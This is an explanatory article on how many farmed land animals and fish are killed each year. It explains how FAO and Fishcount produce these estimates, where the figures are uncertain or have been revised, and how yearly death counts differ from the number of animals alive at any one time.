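# How many farmed land animals and fish are killed each year

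## What the yearly totals count and why people compare them

People kill about 88 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and well over a trillion fish. The figure for land animals comes from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which collects slaughter statistics from governments, fills the gaps with its own estimates and publishes the results in its FAOSTAT database. The latest release, FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), runs to 2024, and Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a yearly compilation for animal advocates, adds up the figures for each species. FAO records fish only by weight, so Fishcount, a research project led by Alison Mood, estimates their number by dividing the tonnes of each species by an estimated weight per fish.

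| Animals | Killed per year | Range | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 87.9 billion | none given | 2024 | Faunalytics, from FAO data |
| Farmed finfish | 124 billion | 78–171 billion | 2019 | Fishcount |
| Farmed finfish | 133 billion | 86–181 billion | 2022 | Fishcount |
| Wild finfish | about 1.6 trillion (midpoint) | 1.1–2.2 trillion | yearly average, 2000–2019 | Fishcount |

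Finfish are fish in the ordinary sense, not shellfish such as shrimp, crabs and squid. Including shellfish would add a great deal, since Fishcount estimates farmed crustaceans alone at 630 billion in 2022 (range 310 to 950 billion). The fish figures also leave out fish that die on farms before harvest, and wild fish that crews discard at sea or catch illegally.

The total for land animals is inexact, even though it is given without a range. Faunalytics puts it at 87,896,729,120, but the data for some species and countries are incomplete, so the last digits are meaningless. The total also depends on which species are counted. Earlier editions covered only cows, chickens, pigs and sheep. When the compilers added the other species in 2024, they found that people killed 4.2 billion ducks that year, more than the number of sheep, pigs and cows combined.

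Two older rounded figures are still widely quoted. "80 billion" land animals is rounded from the 2022 total, which Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* gives as 83 billion. "Between 1 and 3 trillion" wild fish, which appears in Change For Animals Foundation's *Don't Forget About the Fish*, comes from Mood's first estimate of 0.97 to 2.7 trillion a year for 1999–2007. Her later work has narrowed that range.

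### Deaths per year and animals alive

Every figure in the table is a flow, a number of deaths in twelve months. The number of animals alive at a time is a stock, the count one would get by visiting all the world's farms on a single day. In a steady population a simple rule connects them:

number alive ≈ number killed per year × average lifespan in years

A farm that kills one chicken a day, 365 a year, and keeps each for 40 days has 40 chickens on any given day. Dividing the number alive on a given day by the number killed per day gives the lifespan in days. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, uses both the number alive and the number killed in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* lists his figures. The last column below comes from dividing those figures in the same way.

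| Species | Killed per year | Alive at a time | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 69 billion | 25 billion | about 4 months |
| Pigs | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 8 months |
| Sheep | 600 million | 1 billion | 20 months |
| Cattle | 300 million | 1.5 billion | 5 years |

Cattle rank last by number killed each year but second by number alive. Chickens rank first by both measures, outnumbering cattle 230 to one in yearly deaths and about 17 to one among living animals.

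The 25 billion figure is probably too high because of a mix-up between the two measures. For 2018, FAOSTAT listed about 9 billion living chickens in the United States, when the true number was nearer 2 billion, because FAO had entered a year's production as the number alive. Correcting this error lowers the world stock for that year from 23.7 billion to about 16.7 billion, and the implied average life to about three months.

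Even a correct average lifespan for chickens combines broilers, which are raised for meat, with laying hens, which live much longer. Recent figures from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, suggest that broilers live about seven weeks, since 76.2 billion are killed each year and 10.1 billion are alive at any time. French official statistics show that 780 million broilers and 40 million hens are killed in a year, a ratio of about twenty to one. The broilers die at 44 days on average and the hens at 17 months, so on any given day France has about 94 million broilers and 56 million hens, a ratio of less than two to one.

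Among the smallest farmed animals, the ranking depends on whether we count yearly deaths or animals alive at one time. Rethink Priorities estimates that 472 billion farmed insects (black soldier flies and mealworms only) and 440 billion farmed shrimp are killed each year. But 230 billion shrimp are alive at one time, compared with only 38 billion insects, because the insects live about a month. The insect figures are very uncertain, with a 90% interval for deaths of 51 billion to 2.6 trillion.

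The rule fails when a population is not steady. Faunalytics suggests that swine fever and the culls that followed explain a sharp dip in pig slaughter in 2019 and 2020, and for such years the division gives a misleading lifespan. Early deaths are a more lasting problem, because a fish that dies on a farm before harvest is part of the stock while it lives but never enters the slaughter figure. Rethink Priorities allows for these fish by assuming that they live half as long as those that reach harvest, and estimates that 223 billion farmed finfish are alive at a time. MacAskill's figure is 100 billion. The size of the gap suggests how much these estimates depend on assumptions about age and early death, and the data behind those assumptions are limited. For 92% of species, which make up only 22% of the tonnage, Rethink Priorities had to fill in a missing harvest age or death rate with the median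 of the others.

The rule does not apply to wild fish at all, since fishing causes only a fraction of their deaths. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on animal suffering, made a rough estimate of about 13 trillion fish in the sea, based on their total weight. In *One Trillion Fish*, he also cites later work that puts the number between 125 and 354 trillion. Either way, most wild fish spend nearly all their lives beyond human control, and fishing affects how the ones it catches die.

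### Severity, duration and number

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good, and then act on the answer. Many of them rank problems by scale, tractability (how much extra effort would achieve) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). The group Animal Charity Evaluators also uses these criteria to choose among kinds of animal advocacy.

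The yearly totals come in under scale. *How much physical suffering is there?*, a post on the movement's online forum, gives the reason for wanting them: to find the cause that reduces suffering most cheaply, one first needs a rough picture of how much suffering there is. A death count is only part of that picture. Mood and her co-author Phil Brooke cite a fuller measure from the World Society for the Protection of Animals, a charity, which Fishcount writes as

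magnitude of welfare problem = severity × duration × numbers

The number to use depends on the harm. If the harm lasts an animal's whole life, as crowding does, the relevant number is how many animals are alive at any time, which equals yearly deaths times lifespan in years. If the harm is slaughter itself, which lasts seconds, minutes or hours, the relevant number is yearly deaths. Using yearly deaths for both treats a broiler's seven weeks of life and a dairy cow's several years as equal.

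The first two terms have a basis in welfare science. *Welfare concepts* (2008) defines the best overall assessment of poor welfare as a function of how severe the effect on the individual is and how long it lasts. Welfare Footprint, a research project, tries to measure both. Its researchers sort pain into four grades (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and estimate the time an animal spends in each. They estimate that a conventional broiler suffers at least 50 hours of disabling pain and 30 seconds of excruciating pain over its life. The worst method of slaughter adds 93 seconds of disabling pain and 6 seconds of excruciating pain. A hen in a battery cage suffers at least 431 hours of disabling pain, between eight and nine times the broiler's figure, though each bird adds one to a count of deaths.

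Multiplying the three terms into a single total would require knowing how many hours of disabling pain are as bad as a minute of excruciating pain. The researchers don't know this, so they keep the four grades of pain separate. The formula also has no term for pleasure or contentment, so it can estimate the size of a problem but not whether an animal's life is good or bad overall. It also doesn't settle the moral weight of a fish's suffering compared with a chicken's or a human's.

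### Comparisons by number alone

The best-known comparison of fish with land animals is probably a newspaper column by the philosopher Peter Singer. Project Syndicate distributed it, and The Guardian ran it on 14 September 2010 under the headline "Fish: the forgotten victims on our plate", as VegNews' *Peter Singer Article on Fish* records. The column discussed Mood's first report, *Worse things happen at sea*, published the month before. Singer compared her lower figure of one trillion wild fish with FAO's 60 billion land animals, and divided both by the human population to get 150 fish and nine land animals per person. Her upper figure, 2.7 trillion, would have given about 400 fish per person.

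Singer's case rested on more than the count. Much of the column describes how fish die, suffocating on deck or hanging for hours from hooks and in gill nets, and sets out the evidence that they feel pain. Those are the severity and duration terms of the formula, which the comparison of 150 with nine leaves out. Including duration greatly reduces the weight of the fish deaths. Suppose each of a trillion fish takes an hour to die. Together they spend about 114 million years dying each year. In the same time, MacAskill's 25 billion chickens live through 25 billion years on farms, about 220 times as much. Even if a fish's suffering counts for as much as a chicken's, an hour of suffocation would have to be about 220 times as bad as an average hour on a chicken farm for the two problems to be the same size. That is possible, since many chicken hours may be only mildly unpleasant and suffocation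 is probably terrible, but the two death counts don't show that the comparison depends on how bad those hours are.

Tomasik, who was used to thinking of 60 billion chickens a year worldwide, was surprised by the same report's figure of a trillion fish. He suspected that promoting less painful killing of fish was among the most cost-effective ways to help vertebrates in the short term. Besides the number of fish, his reasons included the cruelty of the methods and a case that suggested progress was possible. After a British advisory council called in 1996 for a humane way to kill farmed trout in bulk, engineers had an electric stunning system in use within about ten years. He also liked that humane slaughter leaves the number of fish killed roughly unchanged, so nobody has to work out first whether catching fewer would be good or bad for the other animals in the sea.

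Some comparisons mix the two measures. *Why animals matter for effective altruism* compares the roughly 7 billion humans then alive with yearly animal deaths: more than 60 billion land animals on farms (2013), between 38 and 128 billion fish on farms (2011), and, on Mood's estimate, 0.97 to 2.7 trillion fish caught in the wild. For land animals, that gives a ratio of nearly nine to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio compares deaths over a year with people alive at one time. Comparing living land animals with living humans gives about four to one on MacAskill's figures, or less if the count of living chickens is too high. Comparing yearly deaths for both gives about a thousand to one, since roughly 60 million people die each year.

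In 2024 Mood and Brooke published a more systematic comparison of all the vertebrates that people killed for food and feed in 2019, as far as FAO's data cover them. Wild finfish made up 17% of the weight but an estimated 87.5% of the individuals, because they are small. The average wild-caught fish weighed an estimated 41 to 81 grams. About half of all wild-caught fish are made into fishmeal and oil, most of which is fed to farmed fish and shrimp.

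The 87.5% figure uses the midpoint of each estimate. With the lowest estimate for wild fish and the highest for farmed fish, the share for wild fish is still just under 80%. The decision to count only vertebrates affects the share more. Adding the 550 billion farmed crustaceans that Fishcount estimates for 2020 would lower it to about two-thirds, and adding wild-caught shrimp and krill would lower it further.

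## How FAO counts slaughtered land animals

Every year, FAO sends governments a questionnaire on how many animals of each species the country had, how many it slaughtered and how much meat they yielded. Many governments leave some or all of it blank. In *FAOSTAT Food and Agricultural Data*, the FAO statistician Irina Kovrova (2020) lists where FAO looks next: the websites of national statistical offices, the European Union's statistical agency Eurostat, and unofficial sources such as the trade publisher Oil World. FAO calculates any figures that are still missing.

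FAO's slaughter figure for a country covers every animal slaughtered there during the year, wherever the animal came from. A pig that a Danish farmer sells to a German slaughterhouse counts toward Germany's total, not Denmark's, so the world total includes it once.

FAO's guide to livestock statistics separates inspected slaughter from farm or private slaughter. The inspected figures come from public and industrial slaughterhouses, meat plants and large poultry farms, which record the animals they kill and usually report monthly. Farm or private slaughter takes place in small slaughterhouses, in butchers' shops and on farms, mostly for the farmer's own consumption. Countries produce figures for it once a year, and these are "essentially rough estimates". Some countries report only their commercial slaughter, but FAO's yearly data are meant to cover all slaughter, including animals that people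 kill for their own use, according to a note in Our World in Data's *Total meat production* (2026). The totals are therefore less reliable for countries where many households kill their own chickens and goats than for countries where nearly all animals pass through large plants.

### How FAO fills the gaps

Two formulas connect the figures that FAO collects:

animals slaughtered = live animals × off-take rate

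meat produced = animals slaughtered × average carcass weight

The off-take rate is the share of a herd or flock that goes to slaughter in a year. It exceeds 100% for animals that live less than a year, because a farm raises several generations in that time. When a country reports its live animals but not its slaughter, FAO estimates the off-take rate with an "ensemble approach" that combines several statistical models, and then applies the first formula. In the second formula, any two of the values give the third.

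Suppose a country reports only that it has 20 million chickens. FAO estimates an off-take rate of 400% and a carcass weight of 1.5 kg, so it enters 80 million chickens slaughtered and 120,000 tonnes of meat. If the true rate is 500%, the country slaughtered 100 million chickens and produced 150,000 tonnes. Because the estimated rate is 20% too low, both results are also 20% too low, and no later step in the calculation corrects them.

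The rate for chickens is hard to guess because it depends on how a country farms them. The French figures for broilers and hens combined give a rate of nearly 550%. FAOSTAT's 2017 figures for Ethiopia show 17 million slaughtered from a flock of about 60 million, a rate of less than 30%. Village chickens live longer than broilers, but that rate implies that they live more than three years, so one of the Ethiopian figures is probably wrong too.

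An error in the number of live animals also carries over into estimates of the number slaughtered. *Equid population dynamics in Mexico over five decades* compares FAOSTAT with Mexico's own census for horses, donkeys and mules. The census found 1.60 million in 2022, while FAOSTAT has 12.99 million. Multiplying FAOSTAT's figure by a correct off-take rate would give about eight times too many deaths, though these animals hardly affect the world total.

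If a country reports its meat production but not how many animals it slaughtered, FAO can calculate the missing number from the meat. Rosa's *Imputation and Synchronisation of Livestock Commodities* describes a version of FAO's software that does this. In the invented country, dividing 150,000 tonnes of meat by 1.5 kg a bird gives the correct 100 million birds. But if the birds really weighed 1.2 kg, the country slaughtered 125 million, and the calculation misses a fifth of them.

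Trade in live animals complicates the first formula. Singapore slaughtered about 47 million chickens in 2017 and imported about the same number alive, while its own flock was under 4 million, most of them laying hens. No ordinary off-take rate applied to that flock would give 47 million. FAO's programmers originally planned to include imports and exports. According to Rosa, in *Livestock production imputation module*, they tested the calculation with and without trade data, found that the trade data often produced outliers and impossible swings in meat production, and left the data out. Where a country has slaughter figures but no livestock figures, the module keeps the slaughter figures, on the assumption that the country depends entirely on imports. Leaving out trade probably affects the figures for single countries more than the world total, since the roughly 1.8 billion chickens traded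 alive across borders in 2017 were less than 3% of those slaughtered.

### How much of the total is official

The closest available measure is the share of countries that answer the questionnaire. In a paper for the African Commission on Agricultural Statistics, FAO (2025) reports response rates of 64% in 2018, 73% in 2019 and 61% in 2024. Africa's response rate was 42% in 2024. Northern Africa's fell from a peak of 80% in 2021 to 25%, and Western Africa's fell from 75% to 25% in a single year.

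These rates give every country equal weight, so China's response counts as much as Malta's. They can overstate how much official data FAO has, because Montero-Serrano, Kovrova and Munyeshyaka (2019), in *Quality indicators (draft)*, count a questionnaire as filled if it contains any data at all. They can also understate it, because FAO may find official figures for a country that never answered. Montero-Serrano and colleagues suggest a better measure, based on the flag FAO attaches to each value to mark it as official, estimated, imputed and so on. It divides the sum of the official values by the sum of all values. Their draft describes the method but gives no results, and the share of the world's slaughtered chickens that FAO imputes remains unclear.

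The reliability of FAO's figures varies by country. Humane World for Animals' *Number of Chickens Raised for Meat Annually* (2020) reproduces FAO's figures for 2017. The American figure, 9,050,716,000, exactly matches the US Department of Agriculture's count. Indonesia's figure, 2,847,978,000, was the fourth largest in the list and about 4% of the world total, but it was imputed, and FAO later revised it substantially.

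### The total by species

Chickens make up about nine-tenths of the 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. The FAO figures in the table come from Faunalytics for ducks, Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle, and Sentient Media for geese, rabbits and turkeys. The Sentient Media figures are rounded daily numbers multiplied by 365. The chicken figure is the 2024 total minus the other rows, so it is approximate.

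| Animals | Slaughtered per year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | about 79 billion | 2024 |
| Ducks | 4.2 billion | 2024 |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 2021 |
| Geese | about 730 million | 2022 |
| Sheep | 617 million | 2021 |
| Rabbits | about 550 million | 2022 |
| Turkeys | about 510 million | 2022 |
| Goats | 501 million | 2021 |
| Cattle | 332 million | 2021 |

FAO's series begins in 1961, and the total has risen more or less continuously since. Faunalytics' *Worldwide Animal Slaughter Statistics* gives 52 billion animals slaughtered in 2004, of which 47 billion, or nine-tenths, were chickens. Chickens also account for nearly nine-tenths of the growth since 2004. Cattle slaughter rose only from 291 million to 332 million between 2004 and 2021.

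Growth in slaughter has slowed. The Poultry Site's *Global Poultry Trends 2014* (2014) reports that the number of chickens slaughtered rose from 40.6 billion in 2000 to 59.9 billion in 2012, or 3.3% a year. Between that 2012 figure and FAO's 76.3 billion for 2023, growth averaged 2.2% a year. The average bird also grew heavier between 2000 and 2012, from 1.44 to 1.55 kg, so meat production rose faster than the number of birds slaughtered. In 2024 the total for all land animals grew by 1.85%, still about twice as fast as the human population.

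### Revisions and anomalies

FAO revises figures for past years as well as adding new ones. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2025) put the total for 2023 at 85.4 billion. The next edition gives 87.9 billion for 2024, an increase of 1.85%, which implies about 86.3 billion for 2023. The revision of nearly 0.9 billion animals is only 1% of the total but more than half of the growth from 2023 to 2024. Comparing the first published figures for each year would give growth of 2.9% instead of 1.85%.

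Revision is easier to see in the duck figures. Almost all of the 35% rise between Faunalytics' figures of 3.1 billion for 2022 and 4.2 billion for 2024 must be revision. Our World in Data, using the FAO figures available in July 2023, had already found 4.31 billion ducks for 2021. If both old figures were right, production fell by more than a quarter in one year and then recovered almost completely. Faunalytics' *Why Don’t More Animal Advocates Talk About Ducks?* gives nearly 4.2 billion for 2023, about the same as for 2024. World poultry meat production grew by just 5% from 2022 to 2024, according to the FAOSTAT figures in Protein Report's *World poultry meat production*. The 3.1 billion seems to come from a release whose duck figures FAO later raised.

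Indonesia's chicken figures show how a revision can create false growth within a single series. The imputed figure of 2.85 billion chickens slaughtered in 2017 was implausibly low. FAOSTAT also listed 2.18 billion living chickens, of which 167 million were laying hens. Dividing the rest by the number slaughtered gives meat chickens an average life of more than eight months, but Indonesian broilers rarely live beyond 35 days. A later copy of the series, *Indonesia - Chicken Meat Slaughtering*, lists 4.51 billion for 2017 but 2.74 billion for 2016, a 65% increase in slaughter that did not happen.

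The break may come from the software, which lets its operators recalculate either every year from 1990 or only the last three. In a series that ends in 2019, the last three years begin with 2017. New official figures for only those years could also cause the break. Even the higher slaughter number implies that the birds live more than five months if the flock figure is right, so the flock figure is probably too high. The flock figure has since grown. For 2022, *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* gives FAOSTAT flock figures of 3.48 billion for Indonesia and 1.53 billion for the United States, although Indonesia produced less than a fifth as much chicken meat.

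A revision can also make the data worse. The Poultry Site's *Global Poultry Trends* (2011) reports that FAO had cut its estimate of India's poultry production by around two million tonnes, to about 680,000 tonnes in 2009. The site's contacts in India thought the new figures were far too low, and the site kept the old ones in its table. FAOSTAT lists 2.5 billion chickens slaughtered in India in 2017, which suggests the contacts were right.

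According to Faunalytics, Belarus and Guyana now slaughter far more land animals per person than any other country. The figures count animals where they are slaughtered, not where they are eaten, so a high rate isn't necessarily an error. New Zealand slaughters nearly one cow per inhabitant because it exports so much beef. Belarus has about nine million people, so even 40 animals per person would mean 360 million, roughly half the number of chickens Canada slaughtered in 2017. A country with a large poultry industry and foreign customers could slaughter that many, and Belarus also led for chickens in the 2025 edition.

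Guyana's rate is harder to judge because the country has fewer than a million people. An error of eight million chickens would be negligible in the world total but would change Guyana's rate by about ten per person. In the 2025 edition, Brunei ranked second for chickens, and Greece and Sri Lanka led for ducks. A year later, Hungary and China led for ducks. Farming doesn't change that fast, so rankings of small countries need checking against national statistics before anyone relies on them.

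A user who adds up every row in FAOSTAT counts China twice, because there is one row for China as a whole and separate rows for the mainland, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. In 2019 this would have added about 11 billion extra chickens. *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* probably made this mistake. It added up FAO's country figures and got 137 million tonnes of chicken meat for 2022, when the world produced 139 million tonnes of poultry meat of all kinds. Chicken is normally about 88% of poultry meat, which would be about 122 million tonnes. The excess of 15 million tonnes is close to the 15.8 million tonnes the article lists for mainland China.

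Faunalytics' total is also close to the sum of FAO's figures for individual species. FAO's world figures for 2023 include 76.3 billion chickens and nearly 4.2 billion ducks. Adding the less numerous species in the table gives about 85.1 billion animals, compared with the 85.4 billion that Faunalytics published.

Adding up countries' figures can also produce a total that is too low. In the 2026 data, Our World in Data's *Number of poultry birds* (2026) found false jumps in the number of living poultry in Europe, because Germany, Italy and Spain, among others, had no figures for some recent years. Our World in Data replaced its own European totals with FAO's.

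### Deaths outside the count

The largest omission is probably the male chicks of the egg industry. They lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill most of them within about a day. FAO counted 7.8 billion laying hens in 2017, according to Humane World for Animals. If hens live 17 months on average, as they do in France, farms replace about 5.5 billion of them a year, and roughly one male hatches for every female. That suggests hatcheries kill up to 5.5 billion male chicks a year, minus those that small farms raise for meat and those in countries that have banned the killing.

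The American slaughter figure for 2017 includes 135 million mature birds, mostly hens past their laying years, and Animal Justice's *2024 Canadian Slaughter Statistics* lists 27 million laying and breeding birds among Canada's 864 million slaughtered animals. It is unclear how many other countries include laying hens in their figures.

FAO also leaves out animals that die on farms or on the way to slaughter. About 5% of broilers in the United States and 6 to 7% in Indonesia die before slaughter. If the worldwide rate is 5 to 7%, some 4 to 6 billion chickens die this way each year. Adding these chickens and the male chicks would bring the number of land animals that die in farming to roughly 98 billion a year.

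Disease culls vary too much from year to year for a useful average. African swine fever led to the destruction of more than half of China's pigs by the end of 2019, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank, cited in Feedinfo's *2019 Global Livestock Population* (2021). Pigs that farmers bury or burn never become meat, so in an epidemic the slaughter figure can fall while the number of pigs killed rises. Faunalytics had difficulty finding official cull numbers, and cites research suggesting that any official numbers were probably too low.

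FAO doesn't count hunted animals as livestock, because its definition covers wild species only when people keep them in captivity. It suggests that countries publish figures for game meat separately, but the number of animals hunters killed can't be worked out from a weight of mixed game. FAO's livestock numbers also omit mink, foxes and other animals farmed for fur. Its data on some small farmed animals are incomplete too. In 2019 it had figures for rodent farming only from Peru and Bolivia, although many African households raise guinea pigs in their kitchens.

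## How fish numbers are estimated from weight

FAO publishes no average weights for fish, so Fishcount has to estimate one for each species before it can turn tonnes into numbers:

number of fish = total weight caught ÷ average weight of one fish

Dividing a yearly catch of 33,000 tonnes of Atlantic wolffish by an average weight of 6.8 kg gives about 5 million fish. Average weights are hard to find because data on the size of caught fish are scarce and size varies greatly within a species. For example, longline boats in the western and central Pacific catch yellowfin tuna 90 to 160 cm long, while pole-and-line boats catch them at 20 to 70 cm.

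### The 2024 estimate for wild fish

*Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) uses tonnages from FishStatJ, FAO's fisheries database. The finfish catch averaged 77.3 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2019, and FAO divides it into 1,725 categories. These range from single species to genera, families and "Marine fishes nei" ("not elsewhere included").

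Mood and Brooke then searched Google and Google Scholar for each species' scientific name together with phrases such as "average weight", starting with the species that had the largest catches. Including weights from Fishcount's 2010 study, they collected 805, mostly from research articles, seafood marketing websites and government publications. They ranked these by type and used only the best type available for each species:

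1. Mean, average or usual weights of fish at capture or at market, and mean weights of mature fish from scientific surveys.
2. Simple ranges, weights described as "common", and other survey averages.
3. Weights calculated from lengths.

This left 691 weights, of which 483 were averages and only 34 came from lengths. Lengths rank last partly because converting an average length gives too low a weight. The conversion formula is weight = a × length^b, where a and b are constants for the species. Suppose b is 3 and a catch consists of one fish of 10 cm and one of 20 cm. Their average length is 15 cm, and a fish of that length weighs 3,375a, but the average weight of the two fish is 4,500a. Using the lower weight would overstate the number of fish by a third.

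The estimated mean weight for each species is usually a range, from the lowest to the highest of the selected weights. The 691 weights produced 480 of these ranges, which cover 62% of the tonnage and give an estimate of 720 billion to 1.5 trillion fish a year.

For the other 38% of the tonnage, Mood and Brooke used a generic mean weight, which is the average for all the fish in the same genus whose weight they had estimated. If they had no data for a genus, they used the family, then the order, then the class, and finally all species together. This 38% adds 340 to 690 billion fish to the estimate.

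The weakest part of the estimate is the 19% of tonnage in the two categories "Marine fishes nei" and "Freshwater fishes nei", which Asian countries report more than any others. Nobody knows which species these are, so their generic weight is an average over a whole class or over all fish. These fish make up about a fifth of the total number. If they weigh twice this average, the total is about a tenth too high, and if they weigh half of it, the total is about a fifth too low.

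### Anchoveta and the yearly swings

The anchoveta, a small anchovy that Peru and Chile catch in the southeast Pacific, made up about 9% of the world's finfish catch by weight in 2000–2019 but 28% by number. Its catch varies greatly with ocean conditions.

| Year | Anchoveta catch | Estimated number (midpoint) | Implied weight per fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.3 million tonnes | 760 billion | about 15 g |
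| 2014 | 3.1 million tonnes | 210 billion | about 15 g |

A tonne contains about 67,000 anchoveta weighing 15 g each, but only 500 skipjack tuna weighing 2 kg each. The number of fish caught can therefore change a lot even when the total weight hardly does. According to *Estimated wild-caught finfish numbers by year (2000-2019)*, a supplement to the 2024 paper, boats landed 79.2 million tonnes in 2000 and 79.4 million in 2019, but the estimated number of fish fell from 2.1 trillion to 1.4 trillion.

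The estimate was lowest in 2016, at 1.3 trillion fish, 780 billion fewer than in 2000. Anchoveta account for 540 billion of the difference, unidentified marine fish for 110 billion, sandeels for 66 billion and capelin for 50 billion. All other species together account for less than 4 billion. Some of the change in unidentified fish may not be real. Their generic weight depends on the mix of identified species each year, so a large anchoveta catch lowers it and raises the estimated number of unidentified fish, even if those were caught on the other side of the Pacific.

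The method also uses the same anchoveta weight every year, although the size of the fish changes. In 2026 Peru set a quota of 1.91 million tonnes for the first season in its north-central zone, equal to almost 130 billion fish at 15 g each. According to Semana Económica's *Resultados para Pesca* (2026), warm water then drove the fish deeper and increased the share of juveniles, making the season the weakest since 2023. Gestión's *El Niño causa gran caída en pesca de anchoveta en Perú* (2026) reports a steep fall in the industrial catch since April. Peláez's *Produce descarta segunda temporada de anchoveta* (2026) reports that in October the government ruled out a second season in the zone to protect the species' ability to reproduce. The number of anchoveta caught in 2026 will probably be low, but if many of the fish were juveniles, which weigh less, dividing the catch by 15 g will underestimate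 it.

Fishing for even smaller species would have a larger effect on the number of fish killed. Companies are trying to develop fisheries for lanternfish, which live in deep water and weigh 0.8 to 3.3 g. One million tonnes of lanternfish, just over 1% of the current catch by weight, would add between 300 billion and 1.25 trillion fish.

### What the range means

The estimate ranges from 1.1 trillion fish, if every species has the highest weight selected for it, to 2.2 trillion, if every species has the lowest. Mood and Brooke attach no probability to this range, so it is not a confidence interval. Its width depends partly on how many weights they found. A species with one published average weight gets a single value, while a species with several gets a range, even though more is known about it.

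If the only errors were in the weights, and the errors for different species were independent, the range would probably be too wide, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out. But the range doesn't account for errors in the tonnages. If the true catch is 10% larger than FAO's figure, both ends of the range should be 10% higher. Countries often under-report small-scale, inland and recreational fishing. Some have also over-reported their catch, and a correction to China's figures lowered the world catch figures for 2006 and 2016 by around 2%.

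The midpoint of the range for all wild-caught fish, 1.6 trillion, isn't necessarily the most likely value. For anchoveta in 2014, the range was about 110 to 310 billion fish, which corresponds to average weights of about 28 g and 10 g. The midpoint of that range is 210 billion, but dividing the catch by the middle weight, 19 g, gives about 160 billion. Similarly, the overall range implies that the average wild-caught fish weighs 36 to 73 g, and dividing the total catch by the middle of those weights gives 1.4 trillion.

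Mood and Brooke repeated the calculation in seven other ways. Five used different rules for ranking the weights, and a sixth assumed that weights from marketing websites were for fish without heads and guts. All six gave results close to 1.1–2.2 trillion. The seventh used a method similar to Fishcount's original one for mixed categories, which combined the lowest weight of the smallest species with the highest weight of the largest. It gave 1.0–2.6 trillion. The total therefore doesn't depend much on the selection rules. But all seven used the same tonnages and drew on the same collection of weights, so they can't show whether the weights are right.

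### Revisions since 2010

Fishcount has published three main estimates of the wild catch. They cover different periods, so the last column of the table shows the 2024 method's estimate for each period. The figure for 2007–2016 is the average of the yearly estimates in the supplement.

| Published | Period | Estimate (trillion a year) | 2024 method, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1999–2007 | 0.97–2.7 | 1.1–2.4 |
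| 2019 | 2007–2016 | 0.79–2.3 | about 1.0–2.0 |
| 2024 | 2000–2019 | 1.1–2.2 | 1.1–2.2 |

The lower figure rose from 0.79 to 1.1 trillion because the estimates cover different periods and the data improved, not because people are catching more fish. For 1999–2007, the new weights raised the lower figure, and the new treatment of mixed categories reduced the upper one. The number of fish caught probably fell between the first two periods, since the midpoint under the 2024 method drops from about 1.8 to 1.5 trillion, mostly because of smaller anchoveta catches.

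These estimates aren't independent, because Mood worked on all of them and 200 of the 691 weights in the latest estimate date from 2010. From the first estimate, Fishcount concluded only that the number was "of the order of a trillion", and the later work supports that.

The wild catch has shown no clear trend since the late 1980s. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) puts it at about 92 million tonnes in 2024, within the range of 86 to 94 million tonnes for that period. That figure includes shellfish, so dividing it by the average weight of a fish would overestimate the number of fish.

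### Fish made into meal and oil

Mood and Brooke estimate that 490 billion to 1.1 trillion of the wild fish caught in 2010 became fishmeal and oil. The midpoint, 810 billion, is 56% of that year's catch by number. These fish made up a little over a fifth of the catch by weight, because they weighed only 15 to 33 g on average.

The 56% may be slightly too high. The tonnage used for meal and oil, 16.6 million tonnes, comes from researchers who tried to include unreported catches, while the total catch comes from FAO and leaves them out. FAO's figure for meal and oil in 2010 is 15.0 million tonnes, which would reduce the share to about 50%. Also, only 53% of the 16.6 million tonnes is identified by species, and Mood and Brooke assumed that nearly all the rest was fish of the same average weight.

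Other estimates of the number of fish used for meal and oil are similar, at 430 billion to 1 trillion a year for 2001–2006 and 460 billion to 1.1 trillion for 2007–2016. Fishcount also estimates that 100 to 300 billion wild fish a year go to other non-food uses. About 70% of fishmeal and 73% of fish oil goes into feed for farmed fish and shrimp, although each tonne of feed contains less of both than it used to.

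Because the fish are so small, limits on this kind of fishing affect many individuals. Marine scientists have suggested that more cautious management could reduce the catch of small species such as anchoveta by six million tonnes. That would be about 8% of the wild catch by weight, but Mood and Brooke estimate that it would be 15% by number, or about 240 billion fish a year.

### Farmed fish

*Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic method but made separate estimates for each country, because farms raise the same species to different sizes. In Thailand, for example, Nile tilapia reach 200 to 500 g in ponds and 500 to 1,000 g in cages. The researchers preferred weights from the country itself, then those from the largest producer or worldwide figures, then those from other countries.

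Their estimate of 124 billion farmed fish for 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion) is based on 196 fish weights. Species with their own weight data made up 81% of the tonnage, a much larger share than for wild fish. Fishcount has since published estimates of 126 billion for 2020, 130 billion for 2021 and 133 billion for 2022. The number has probably risen further, since FAO reports that production of farmed aquatic animals, including shellfish, passed 100 million tonnes for the first time in 2024.

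The farmed estimate depends more on the choice of weights than the wild one does. Using all 229 weights without ranking them would widen the range to 66–269 billion. Government surveys of fish farms provide a check on these weights for only three species. Other sources gave similar weights for Atlantic salmon and rainbow trout, but their minimum weight for American channel catfish was half that in the surveys, which would have doubled the upper estimate for that species.

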